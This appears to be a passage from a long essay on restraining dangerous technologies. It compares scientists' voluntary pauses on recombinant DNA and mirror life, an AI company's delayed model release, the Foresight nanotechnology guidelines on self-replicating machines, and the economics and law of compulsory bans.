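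In 1940 the physicists managed to restrain publication, which they had failed to do in 1939. By then France was falling, and few of them still needed persuading. But they did not restrain research, which Szilard wanted to go faster in America, and the physicists who kept the secret went on to build the bomb.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Molecular biologists restrained their own experiments. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, which would copy it as they multiplied. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. Other biologists raised similar worries at a conference in 1973, and the National Academy of Sciences then asked Berg to lead a committee.

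Berg and ten colleagues published their answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* in July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They urged caution with animal DNA in general but did not ask for a halt. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading. They admitted that the risks were potential and that no harm had been demonstrated. Several of them did such research themselves. Laboratories in the United States and abroad appear to have kept to the pause.

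About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether and how paused research on recombinant DNA should resume. They agreed that most of it should, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. These included physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to sealed laboratories, and the use of weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants kept the riskiest experiments on hold, including those that copied DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

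In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines. Laboratories that broke them could lose their federal funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to copy the rat insulin gene, broke the rules by using a carrier molecule before the agency had certified it. The agency began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was much safer than the signatories had feared.

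James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it and thought the fears were baseless. In hindsight, the biologists seem to have been too cautious, but nobody could have known that in 1974, and most of them lost only months. The pause also gave them a reason to invent safer bacteria, which a permanent refusal would not have done.

### The appeal against mirror life

Many molecules of life are chiral, meaning they can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Known organisms build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses and amoebae that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it. It could therefore spread through people, animals, crops and wild ecosystems at once.

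Scientists had mentioned the danger as early as 1992, but funders still treated mirror cells as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave researchers a multimillion-dollar grant to design, build and "safely deploy" them. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that some recipients of that grant later helped write the warning against making mirror cells. Two of its authors, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had once hoped to help create mirror life.

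The warning appeared in *Science* in December 2024, with a 300-page technical report. Its 38 authors, who worked in countries including China, India, Brazil and the United States, argued that scientists should not create mirror bacteria and that funders should not pay for attempts. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported that the capability was probably at least a decade away. The authors did not ask anyone to stop making individual mirror molecules, which cannot multiply or evolve and may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly.

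In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined people who had written the warning in signing a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Two of those who wrote the warning said in Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. They had considered a technical fix, making the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories. This might prevent accidents, but it would not stop a malicious user, because someone with moderate training in molecular biology could remove the dependence.

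Scientists still seemed to be heeding the appeal in late 2026. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July that no group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and repeated the estimate that doing so would take 10 to 30 years. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported in November that mirror life still did not exist. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the commitment will last, since nobody is yet able to break it.

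Official bodies have mostly responded with statements and plans. Several American funders have said they will not support work to create mirror life, while the British research funder UKRI has only added mirror biology to its guidance on misuse. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found no sign of one by February. By July, an American and a Chinese arms control organisation had jointly called for national and international frameworks to prevent mirror life (GCBR Organization Updates, 2026), and the British government had promised to work towards reducing the risk. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations on where to put guardrails.

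Deciding where to put them is hard because useful research could bring mirror life closer. The main example is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. It could make mirror drugs much easier to manufacture, but it would also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he would rather nobody built one. He could accept it for production outside cells, if nobody then put it into an organism. The signatories have not settled such questions, and they agree most firmly against creating mirror life itself, which nobody can yet do.

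Some scientists also question how large the danger is. AAI (2025), a news report from the American Association of Immunologists, describes one critic's complaint that the warning did not discuss in enough depth how the immune system might respond or the many drugs that might help. Early computer simulations by Fady's centre suggest that few existing antibiotics would work. The evidence that mirror bacteria would evade immunity is less certain. Fady wants laboratories to test this with experiments that would not bring the creation of mirror bacteria any closer. These experiments matter because the Asilomar statement allows scientists to reconsider only if research shows that the risks are not severe.

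### A company that delayed a release

Companies can restrain themselves too, although they have more reason not to. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme named Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Safeguards diverted some requests to a weaker model.

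Anthropic restricted the release of a dangerous capability it had already built, but it continued to develop models. In Szilard's terms, this was closer to circulating a paper privately than to leaving an experiment undone. The delay could still help defenders by giving them time to repair software before attackers had equally capable tools, though how much it helped is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research organisation, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If the trend held, a rival would have reached the same ability within a year, whatever Anthropic did.

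### Why some efforts held

The recombinant DNA pause worked, and the mirror life appeal has worked so far. Both involved few actors. In 1974 only a limited number of laboratories could do the experiments, and most of their leaders knew each other. Hardly anyone has tried to make a mirror organism. Waiting also meant giving up fairly little. The DNA researchers could continue most of their other work, and nobody was about to profit from mirror bacteria. Both groups stated a condition for resuming, which lets people join a pause without conceding that the work will always be wrong.

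Voluntary restraint can fail even when few actors are involved. In early 1939 only two groups were doing the decisive neutron experiment, and the pact still failed. The French stood to lose both priority and funding by waiting, and the proposed condition, certainty that no harm would follow, was vague. Szilard later suggested extra salary for young physicists who refrained from publishing, since the sacrifice was greatest for people without a reputation. Breit addressed the same problem by promising eventual publication with the original date.

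Anthropic's decision resembles the successes in some ways. It needed nobody else's consent, general release was delayed by about two months, and safeguards gave the company a way to resume. But it covered only one company's product and did not limit competitors. The conditions that help voluntary restraint are therefore least likely where many firms are racing to develop something valuable, which is how Joy described the GNR technologies.

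### Holdouts and the public

The obvious objection to a voluntary pact is that one holdout defeats it. Joliot's publication in 1939 is the best example. Pacts to keep a secret are especially vulnerable, because one paper reveals it to everyone. A pause on experiments is somewhat less vulnerable, because a laboratory that ignores it still has to do the work, often without money or help from the rest of the field. Creating mirror bacteria, for example, would require enormous resources and expertise, according to an article in Think Global Health. If other scientists refuse to supply the parts a lone group lacks, it may take much longer.

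Incomplete restraint can also help. The Americans failed to keep their first secret in 1939 but kept the carbon measurement secret in 1940, and Weart thinks that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The value of a delay depends on the danger. Several years' delay helps greatly against a wartime enemy, but much less against an organism that would do irreversible damage whenever someone released it. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that continued progress could lower the cost of making mirror life and allow a wider range of people to try. If so, a pact among respectable scientists would offer less protection each year.

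Most advocates of the mirror life appeal accept this. The article in Think Global Health says that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and calls for turning it into policy. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urges American policymakers to start early on legislation and treaties, which take a long time. Sana Zakaria of the research organisation RAND Europe told Ireland that scientists and officials often think at first that self-regulation may be enough, but change their minds after working through scenarios of how it could fail. Hughes also thought it inadequate.

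A second objection concerns who makes the rules. Biologists dominated the 1975 Asilomar meeting, and its organisers largely confined the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. The scientists also had an interest in the outcome, because writing their own rules might prevent stricter ones from Congress.

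The best reply is that a pause can give the public time to take part. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at its universities while a panel of residents studied it. The panel recommended letting the research proceed with some additional safeguards, which the city wrote into law in 1977. The residents were able to judge the issue and did not simply ban what frightened them. But they became involved only after scientists had settled the main framework.

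The mirror life scientists have started earlier, with public meetings in several countries while the technology is still out of reach. But such meetings can leave out the option of not developing the technology at all. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes an American workshop with more than 125 participants that discussed how governance and public dialogue might develop alongside the science, "rather than debating whether such work should ever occur". That omission is odd, since the technology's own pioneers do not want it built.

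## Selective relinquishment of designs within a permitted field

The scientists who oppose mirror life want to give up one kind of organism and continue the rest of biology, including research on individual mirror molecules. In 2000, Kurzweil similarly proposed that nanotechnology engineers give up machines that could copy themselves in the wild and continue developing everything else. Several nanotechnologists worked out the details of this idea, including how a machine should receive its instructions, and some of them wanted to make it law.

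### Kurzweil's case against closing a field

Kurzweil defends narrow relinquishment mostly by arguing that nothing broader would work. He began by arguing that benefits and dangers are hard to separate. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he said that biologists were learning to reprogram the processes behind disease and ageing, and that the same knowledge could help a terrorist engineer a pathogen. Banning that knowledge to stop terrorists would also prevent the treatments it could lead to.

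Kurzweil also doubted that nanotechnology was a separate field that anyone could ban. Engineers in many industries have been making things smaller for decades, and he called nanotechnology "simply the inevitable result" of that trend, so there was no single programme to cancel. Anyone writing a ban would have to decide when chipmaking becomes nanotechnology. Any company or country that obeyed it would fall behind its competitors, which he described as "economic suicide".

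His last objection was that a ban would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would end up with all the expertise. In a magazine article excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*, he also worried about secret government programmes. The nanotechnologist Robert Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, supports this objection with a story from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. In 1875 Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets, and as a result, according to Reynolds, "German missiles bombarded London rather than the other way around". But this story illustrates the risk of falling behind a rival. It has little to do with research going underground, because the Germans who built those missiles worked for their own government and British law had never applied to them.

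Later events have weakened Kurzweil's point about miniaturisation. Chipmakers kept shrinking their components for another 25 years without producing an assembler. Drexler's kind of nanotechnology seems to need its own deliberate effort, which governments can decline to fund. Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, told the House Committee on Science in 2003 that a large, well-funded project might reach molecular manufacturing in 10 to 15 years. A project that size would be hard to hide, so a ban might not have driven the work into secrecy.

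Peterson drew the opposite conclusion. She expected laboratory tools to improve everywhere, which could make a later project smaller, faster and harder to monitor. The safest course might therefore be to run one big project soon that all interested parties could watch. If she was right, a ban on a whole field is easiest to enforce while the technology is still very difficult, and people would have to adopt the ban long before the danger was obvious.

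### The Foresight Guidelines

In February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay, twelve people, including Drexler, Merkle, Peterson and Reynolds, spent a weekend in Monterey, California, drafting rules for molecular nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing sponsored the meeting. According to Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, the participants were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when Joy's essay came out. They invited Joy to discuss it at a workshop in May 2000, where he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Neil Jacobstein, who led the session, worked the feedback into the next draft. The Foresight Institute announced the first public version that June in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). Kurzweil later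 presented these rules, which Joy had helped in a small way to write, as the alternative to Joy's proposal.

The central rule is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." Most of the other rules are milder. For instance, developers should discourage evolution within any self-replicating manufacturing system and keep records that would let an investigator trace each copy.

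One technical rule is that a machine carrying its own blueprint should store it in encrypted form, so that any copying error, however small, makes the whole blueprint useless. Evolution depends on small inherited changes that leave the offspring in working order, and the encryption would prevent such changes.

The version of the guidelines on the Foresight Institute's website would allow anyone to have products of molecular manufacturing that did not threaten global security. Where possible, though, developers would share the underlying technology only with "responsible actors" who had agreed to the guidelines.

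Foresight's drafters modelled their guidelines on the American ones for recombinant DNA, but Foresight had no research funding to withhold from anyone who broke the rules. The drafters hoped that insurers would offer discounts to developers who complied, and that those who refused would have less access to patents, technology and markets. Zyvex, an early nanotechnology company that employed both Freitas and Merkle, became the first corporate supporter. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Zyvex's president wanted grant-making agencies, even military ones, to demand a pledge of adherence before funding advanced work, which would have given the guidelines some force. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines perhaps "a bit too cautious", but added that people could relax them later.

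Few others seem to have followed Zyvex. Jacobstein admitted in 2006 that explicit discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult". By then he had rewritten the guidelines as scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments would rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Self-rating might help a conscientious company find its weak points, but a reckless one could overstate its compliance.

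Foresight's drafters expected the rules to be voluntary only at first. They wanted later versions to be specific enough to support an enforceable legal framework, possibly with certified laboratories, random inspections and stiff penalties, but they did not endorse a treaty.

### Broadcast instructions and artificial vitamins

Foresight's central rule prescribes a result but not how to achieve it. Nanotechnologists proposed two main methods: designing the machine to lack either the instructions for copying itself or an ingredient it needs to do so.

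Merkle adopted the full version of his broadcast architecture in 1992. Earlier designs had given each assembler its own computer and a stored set of plans, much as a bacterium carries its own DNA. Merkle removed both and called the resulting machines "gutless wonders". As Freitas and Merkle describe the scheme, an ordinary full-sized computer outside the machines does the computation once, turns the plans into a long series of simple movements, and broadcasts these as commands. A typical command would be to move an arm one nanometre to the left. In Merkle's early designs the signals were pressure waves travelling through the liquid around the machines, and each machine had a sensor to detect them. To make one machine build another, the computer must send every command in the sequence, and neither the original nor the copy contains the plans.

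A machine that leaked out of the factory would receive no commands and so would build nothing. The machines could not evolve either, because natural selection requires inherited variation and they pass none to their copies. If a machine has a slightly deformed arm, its copies do not inherit the deformity, because the computer directs the construction of every copy from the same central plans.

The design also has practical advantages. Freitas and Merkle note that leaving out the plans makes each machine smaller and simpler, and that operators can quickly switch the machines to a new product. An engineer who cared only about cost might therefore choose the safer design. Freitas and Merkle compare the arrangement to a living cell, whose nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. The comparison is imperfect because a cell carries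 its nucleus with it. Kurzweil considered the broadcast architecture impossible in biology for now, although he thought nanotechnology might eventually replace a cell's DNA with instructions from outside.

The vitamin architecture restricts materials instead. A designer makes the machine depend on a part, fuel or chemical that does not exist in nature, much as people depend on vitamins that their bodies cannot make. The factory supplies this ingredient, and every new copy uses some of it. Suppose a thousand machines escape, each carrying enough of the ingredient for two copies. They and their descendants can make only two thousand more machines, however fast they work. If the thousand escaped machines could instead find everything they needed outdoors and doubled every hour, there would be over a billion after 20 hours.

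Engineers can combine the two methods. In Zyvex's exponential assembly scheme, tiny robotic arms would assemble more arms, which would then do the same. The number of arms would grow exponentially, but only while somebody supplied ready-made parts, electrical power and control signals, so an arm that fell off the workbench could not assemble others. Freitas and Merkle count the signals as a broadcast and the parts and power as vitamins.

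### From a guideline to a legal ban

In April 2000, the month of Joy's essay, Freitas (2000) called for something stronger than a guideline in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He proposed an immediate international moratorium on "all artificial life experiments implemented as nonbiological hardware". He defined artificial life as "autonomous foraging replicators", so the proposed moratorium covered only machines that copied themselves, worked without outside control, gathered their own materials and were not made of living matter. It did not cover machines that relied on broadcast instructions, because they were not autonomous.

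Freitas explicitly exempted purely biological replicators and software simulations from the moratorium. He thought the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, which he said people tacitly accepted worldwide, already covered biological replicators, and he considered simulations essential preparatory work. Researchers could therefore have continued to study how a dangerous replicator might behave, as long as they did not build one. He set no date or condition for ending the moratorium.

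The exemption for biology now looks like the weak point of Freitas's moratorium. A mirror bacterium would copy itself, find its own food and need no outside control, yet the moratorium would not cover it. The American guidelines he relied on were mainly a condition of federal funding. Kurzweil's hypothetical cell with nanotechnology in place of DNA would not clearly fall under either the moratorium or the exemption, since it would be neither purely biological nor plainly nonbiological.

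In 2004 Freitas and Merkle proposed a broader rule than the moratorium of 2000, which had banned one described kind of machine. They wrote that nobody should design or construct an artificial replicator unless it was "inherently safe", meaning that its design made it incapable of surviving mutation or evolving, and that it did not compete with living things for resources. All other replicators should be "legally prohibited", with national and international enforcement, and Freitas and Merkle expected designers to demonstrate that theirs were inherently safe. Because the rule covered design as well as construction, it also came close to Joy's idea of limiting knowledge. A complete design for a free-living replicator is the sort of knowledge he feared.

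Freitas repeated the proposal in 2006, in an article written mainly to argue against relinquishment. He thought attempts to block research on molecular manufacturing would fail, and would hold back defensive work by responsible groups in the meantime. He favoured instead "a carefully targeted moratorium or outright legal ban" on the most dangerous systems, with lighter regulation for the rest. Drexler and Phoenix had likewise written in 2004 that building dangerous replicators "can and should be prohibited". Several of the strongest critics of Joy's proposal thus supported a legal ban that is difficult to distinguish from the ban on "unlimited" nanotechnology that Joy suggested in August 2000.

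### What the ban would cost

Manufacturers lose little from a narrow ban if they have no use for the prohibited machine. In 2003 Kurzweil told the House Committee on Science that some self-replication was "really necessary", because useful products would require billions or trillions of tiny devices and copying was the cheapest way to make that many. If he was right, factories would always contain replicators, and only safeguards such as the broadcast architecture would separate them from the dangerous kind.

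Drexler and Phoenix disputed this the following year. A news report, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), presented their paper as an admission that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. In their desktop factory, no single tool can make a copy of itself. Some tools make very small blocks, others join these into larger ones, and so on until the product is big enough to hold. Merkle had described this arrangement, called convergent assembly, in 1997.

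The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in a passage that Freitas quotes, lists five abilities that gray goo would need. It would have to move through the environment, protect itself with a shell, carry its own plans and computers, break down whatever chemicals it found into usable ones, and build things. The tools in a molecular factory would share only the ability to build. Somebody would have to engineer the other four deliberately and fit all five into one small package.

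This makes the ban easy for honest manufacturers to accept, since it takes away nothing they want. It also makes the ban less useful, since the people who would still want a free-living replicator are mostly those who intend harm, who are the least likely to obey. The ban also does not address the dangers of the factories themselves. Jacobstein thought the main risks lay in what people would make with them, including large quantities of cheap conventional weapons. The deliberate abuses Peterson listed for Congress included rapid weapons production, mass surveillance with tiny sensors and new weapons resembling "smart" chemical ones. Foresight's central rule would permit all of these, although the guidelines also called in general terms for restrictions on misuse.

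None of these designs has been built as of 2026, so nanotechnologists lose nothing for now by giving up free-living replicators. But nobody has been able to test whether a broadcast signal or an artificial vitamin would keep a working machine contained, so the judgement that these designs are "inherently safe" is so far based only on drawings.

### The American nanotechnology bill of 2003

The nanotechnologists came closest to official recognition in 2003, when Congress was considering a bill to fund nanotechnology research. After Peterson and Kurzweil testified, Foresight's supporters used the guidelines to help word an amendment. The version the House of Representatives passed in May required a study of whether safe nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies. The study's subjects included self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, encryption and defensive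 technologies. This was only a study, but it would have made the government examine Foresight's main concerns.

Peterson had also asked for a review in which supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing would argue their cases before unbiased physicists. The final law instead ordered a one-time study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine positioning them. Scientists had already demonstrated this, and Reynolds compared the study to studying whether integrated circuits were possible.

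Freitas and Merkle were too pessimistic when they complained that this was all that remained of the House's safety study. Congress had narrowed the question of feasibility much more than the question of safety. The law also ordered a separate study of responsible development, which still covered self-replicating machines. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) includes the proceedings of a workshop held for that study in March 2005.

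Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a centre on the environmental effects of nanotechnology, told the House Committee on Science that most academic researchers saw substantial problems with the idea of self-replicating machines. She wanted funding to go to more immediate hazards, such as the tiny particles already used in sunscreen, whose effects on health were poorly understood. Events have so far supported her priorities. Research on particles dealt with products that people were already using, while a rule on replicators could wait because nobody yet knew how to build one.

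### Joy and Kurzweil on the influenza genome

In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil applied selective relinquishment to the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. Scientists had worked out the full genome and put it in a public database. In *Recipe for Destruction*, an opinion article in the New York Times, the two men called its publication "extremely foolish". They compared the genome to the design of a weapon and argued that publishing it was in some ways worse than publishing plans for an atomic bomb, because making the virus would not require plutonium or enriched uranium.

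They suggested publishing particular findings, such as a mutation that might explain why the influenza virus was so deadly, but sharing the complete sequence only with scientists who gave suitable security assurances. They also wanted international agreements on such publications and a large programme to develop defences, but did not ask virologists to stop studying influenza. The supposed pessimist and the supposed optimist agreed on what to withhold in this case.

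The 1918 influenza genome was a harder case than the free-living replicator because researchers had legitimate uses for the full sequence. A molecular factory can work without machines that survive outdoors, but a scientist studying why the 1918 virus spread so well may need the same sequence as an attacker. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had reviewed the research and supported publication, judging that the benefits outweighed the risks. Joy and Kurzweil were also too late, as they recognised, because anyone could already have copied the genome.

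### Who draws the line

The disagreement over the influenza genome shows that competent people can draw the line in different places. Foresight's drafters wanted to restrict development tools to responsible actors, but someone has to decide who counts as responsible. Jacobstein acknowledged "obvious difficulties" in getting countries to agree on a definition. The guidelines began with a dozen people, several of whom had spent years promoting molecular nanotechnology. Such people understand the machines best, but they also have a reason to draw the line so that their own work is permitted.

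The political theorist Langdon Winner made this objection at the 2003 hearing, telling the House Committee on Science not to leave these questions solely to scientific and engineering elites. That had happened with nuclear power, he said, and basic questions about cost, safety and waste had taken decades to surface. He did not trust professional ethicists to do much better, since bioethicists "rarely say 'no'". He proposed small panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, who would hear evidence from all sides and advise the government. Cambridge residents had done something similar for recombinant DNA in 1976.

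Winner also offered a test that requires little technical knowledge. He preferred technologies whose effects people can reverse. A free-living replicator fails this test because nobody could be sure of recalling every copy, so the test supports Foresight's central rule. But it would also count against releasing long-lasting nanoparticles, which Foresight's drafters wanted developers to manage as an ordinary environmental health issue. Citizens who applied the test might well relinquish more than the nanotechnologists intended.

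Freitas replied to the worry about drawing lines by pointing out that societies draw them constantly. Anyone may buy a highway flare, most American states let only licensed professionals buy skyrockets, and treaties limit nuclear explosives to a handful of countries. Governments also regulate drugs, chemicals and aircraft according to the harm each could do. He expected them to regulate the products of molecular manufacturing likewise, with light rules for some and bans for others.

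This is a good argument that safe and dangerous versions of a technology can be separated, but it doesn't show that regulators could separate them in time. Regulators learned how to classify fireworks and drugs partly from people who had been hurt by them. If a replicator escaped, it might be too late to correct the rules. Regulators would have to rely on simulations and on tests of separate parts, which is presumably one reason Freitas exempted software from his moratorium.

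### Whether a safe design can stay safe

Kurzweil himself explained to Congress how somebody might defeat the broadcast architecture. A machine is supposed to discard its copying instructions after use, but an attacker could alter it to keep them and pass them on to its copies. Designers could give the machine too little memory to hold the complete instructions, but the attacker could add more. Designers could also encrypt the instructions and make them expire, but people had easily stripped similar protections from music files. Kurzweil concluded that any protection "will only work to a certain level of sophistication", so defenders would have to keep improving theirs.

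Freitas and Merkle proposed redundancy to deal with the problem of failure. Their book maps 137 properties of replicator designs, and Jacobstein regarded each as a possible place for a safeguard. If a machine has three safeguards that fail independently, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing, all three will fail together only once in a billion times. This is why Freitas and Merkle could claim an "arbitrarily low probability" of malfunction. The calculation does not apply to sabotage, because an attacker who removes one safeguard will go on to remove the others. Jacobstein conceded that a sophisticated and determined adversary could bypass most guidelines and built-in controls.

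A better reply is that some safeguards are harder to remove than others. The weaker ones only restrain a machine or organism that could otherwise survive outdoors. The proposed nutrient dependence of a mirror bacterium is one of these, and an attacker could remove it fairly easily because the organism already has everything else it needs. Merkle's gutless assembler, by contrast, has no stored plans, no computer to interpret them and no means of finding food, so an attacker would have to invent most of a free-living replicator and build it in. The tools in one of Drexler's factories are even further from being free-living replicators. Designs that leave out dangerous abilities therefore protect much better than designs that include them and restrict their use.

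Even this protection could weaken over time. Once molecular factories existed, an attacker might use one to make the missing memory and computers. The attacker would also need to solve the design problem only once and could then share the files. With this in mind, the drafters proposed restricting development tools more tightly than products.

### Developers who refuse

The Foresight guidelines argue against banning molecular nanotechnology altogether, on the grounds that a ban that was 100 percent effective might avoid the risks, but one that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology in the hands of the 0.01 percent who ignored it. The same argument applies to the guidelines' own rule against free-living replicators. If everyone but a few outlaws obeys the rule, the outlaws can still release a replicator, and one might be enough to cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

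The argument counts more heavily against the broad ban because the incentives differ. Somebody who secretly developed molecular manufacturing while everybody else abstained would have a monopoly on cheap goods, new medicines and advanced weapons. Secretly building gray goo would produce a weapon that could destroy its owner along with everyone else. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology judged that gray goo had essentially no military or commercial value and only limited value to terrorists. Few governments or companies would defy a ban to build it.

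But some people might not need a rational motive. The centre worried about blackmailers and about irresponsible hobbyists like those who release computer viruses. It thought the world probably could not tolerate a community of such hobbyists releasing modified versions of goo. This worry is close to Joy's fear of the lone malcontent, and neither a professional guideline nor the prospect of lost profits would deter such people.

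Freitas wanted governments to monitor for illegal replicators and prepare defences in advance. His calculations led him to think that vigilant monitoring could detect an outbreak in time. Kurzweil also relied on defence, citing how antivirus software had contained computer viruses. If they were right, a narrow ban could work if most people obeyed it, because defenders could deal with the rest. Both men thought it essential to keep the field open because defenders would need to understand molecular machines.

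A government that refused would be harder to handle than a hobbyist. It could pay for its own laboratory, train its own scientists and exclude foreign inspectors. The Foresight Institute's guidelines recommend that governments, companies and individuals who reject responsible principles should "if possible" have poorer access to the technology and its markets. This penalty might hurt a country that depended on others for its molecular factories, but a country that had built its own could ignore it.

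## Legal prohibition of research and development

Some developers refuse to stop because they think the danger is small. Others would gladly stop if everyone did, but expect a rival to overtake them if they stop alone. The best argument for making relinquishment compulsory is that a law binding their rivals too could let this second group stop without being overtaken.

### Why rivals may need a law

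Suppose two companies are developing the same dangerous technology. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one company, depending on what its rival does.

| The company's choice | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 0 |
| Continue, with no penalty | 4 | 1 |
| Continue, with a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without a penalty, the company does better by continuing, whether or not its rival stops. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. The rival has the same payoffs, so both continue and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of 2 for continuing makes stopping the better choice in either case. Both companies then stop, both are better off, and neither pays the penalty. A company can therefore lobby for a ban on something it is doing without contradicting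 itself.

Any expected penalty above 1 would be enough here. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A penalty of 2 therefore works only if the authorities catch more than half of violators, while a penalty of 20 works if they catch more than one in twenty. Legislators might reasonably set harsh sentences for violations that are hard to detect.

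Leaders of AI companies have described their position in similar terms. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives several examples. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. If they meant it, each would rather stop once the others had, so they need assurance more than punishment. A law could provide that assurance. But an executive risks very little by promising restraint on a condition that he doesn't expect anyone to meet.

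Law also binds people who sincerely misjudge the risk. If ten laboratories independently decide whether a dangerous experiment is safe enough, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everybody. A single regulator with the same error rate would wrongly allow the experiment only 10 percent of the time, but it could also wrongly forbid all ten laboratories from doing something safe.

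The argument has two weaknesses. If the technology is actually safe, both companies might get 5 by continuing, and the penalty would only deprive them of that payoff. A statute also doesn't apply to a rival in another country. If only the American company faces a penalty, it stops and gets 0, while the foreign company continues and gets 4.

### What each kind of law reaches

A funding ban restricts only people who depend on government money. Since 1996 Congress has forbidden the federal health department to pay for research that destroys human embryos. In 1998 the biologist James Thomson legally isolated human embryonic stem cells with money from the company Geron.

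A licensing law forbids anyone to carry out an activity without a regulator's approval, regardless of who funds it. In the United States, for instance, nobody may run a commercial nuclear reactor without a federal licence. Developers must show that their work is safe, and the regulator can in effect impose a ban by refusing every application.

Criminal statutes threaten individuals with prison, so they can deter an engineer whose employer would willingly pay a fine. But American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to follow, so the legislature has to define the crime fairly precisely. The American statute on biological weapons does this partly by purpose, making it a crime to grow a germ for use as a weapon but not to grow the same germ for a vaccine. This approach would not work for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive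 tasks, because those who want to ban it fear that it would be dangerous whatever its builders intended.

Treaties bind only the states that join them, and most let a state withdraw. Still, they are the only instruments discussed here that could deal with the foreign rival in the example above.

### Forbidding an activity and forbidding knowledge

Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which is legally much harder than limiting what people build. In the United States, the difficulty is that the First Amendment protects freedom of speech.

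Courts generally treat an experiment as conduct rather than speech, and the Supreme Court has never recognised a constitutional right to experiment, so a government needs only a fairly modest justification to restrict laboratory work for safety. If it forbids scientists to publish a result because of what the result reveals, it is restricting speech for its content, and it usually has to show that the ban is narrowly tailored to a compelling need. The burden is even heavier if it tries to block publication in advance.

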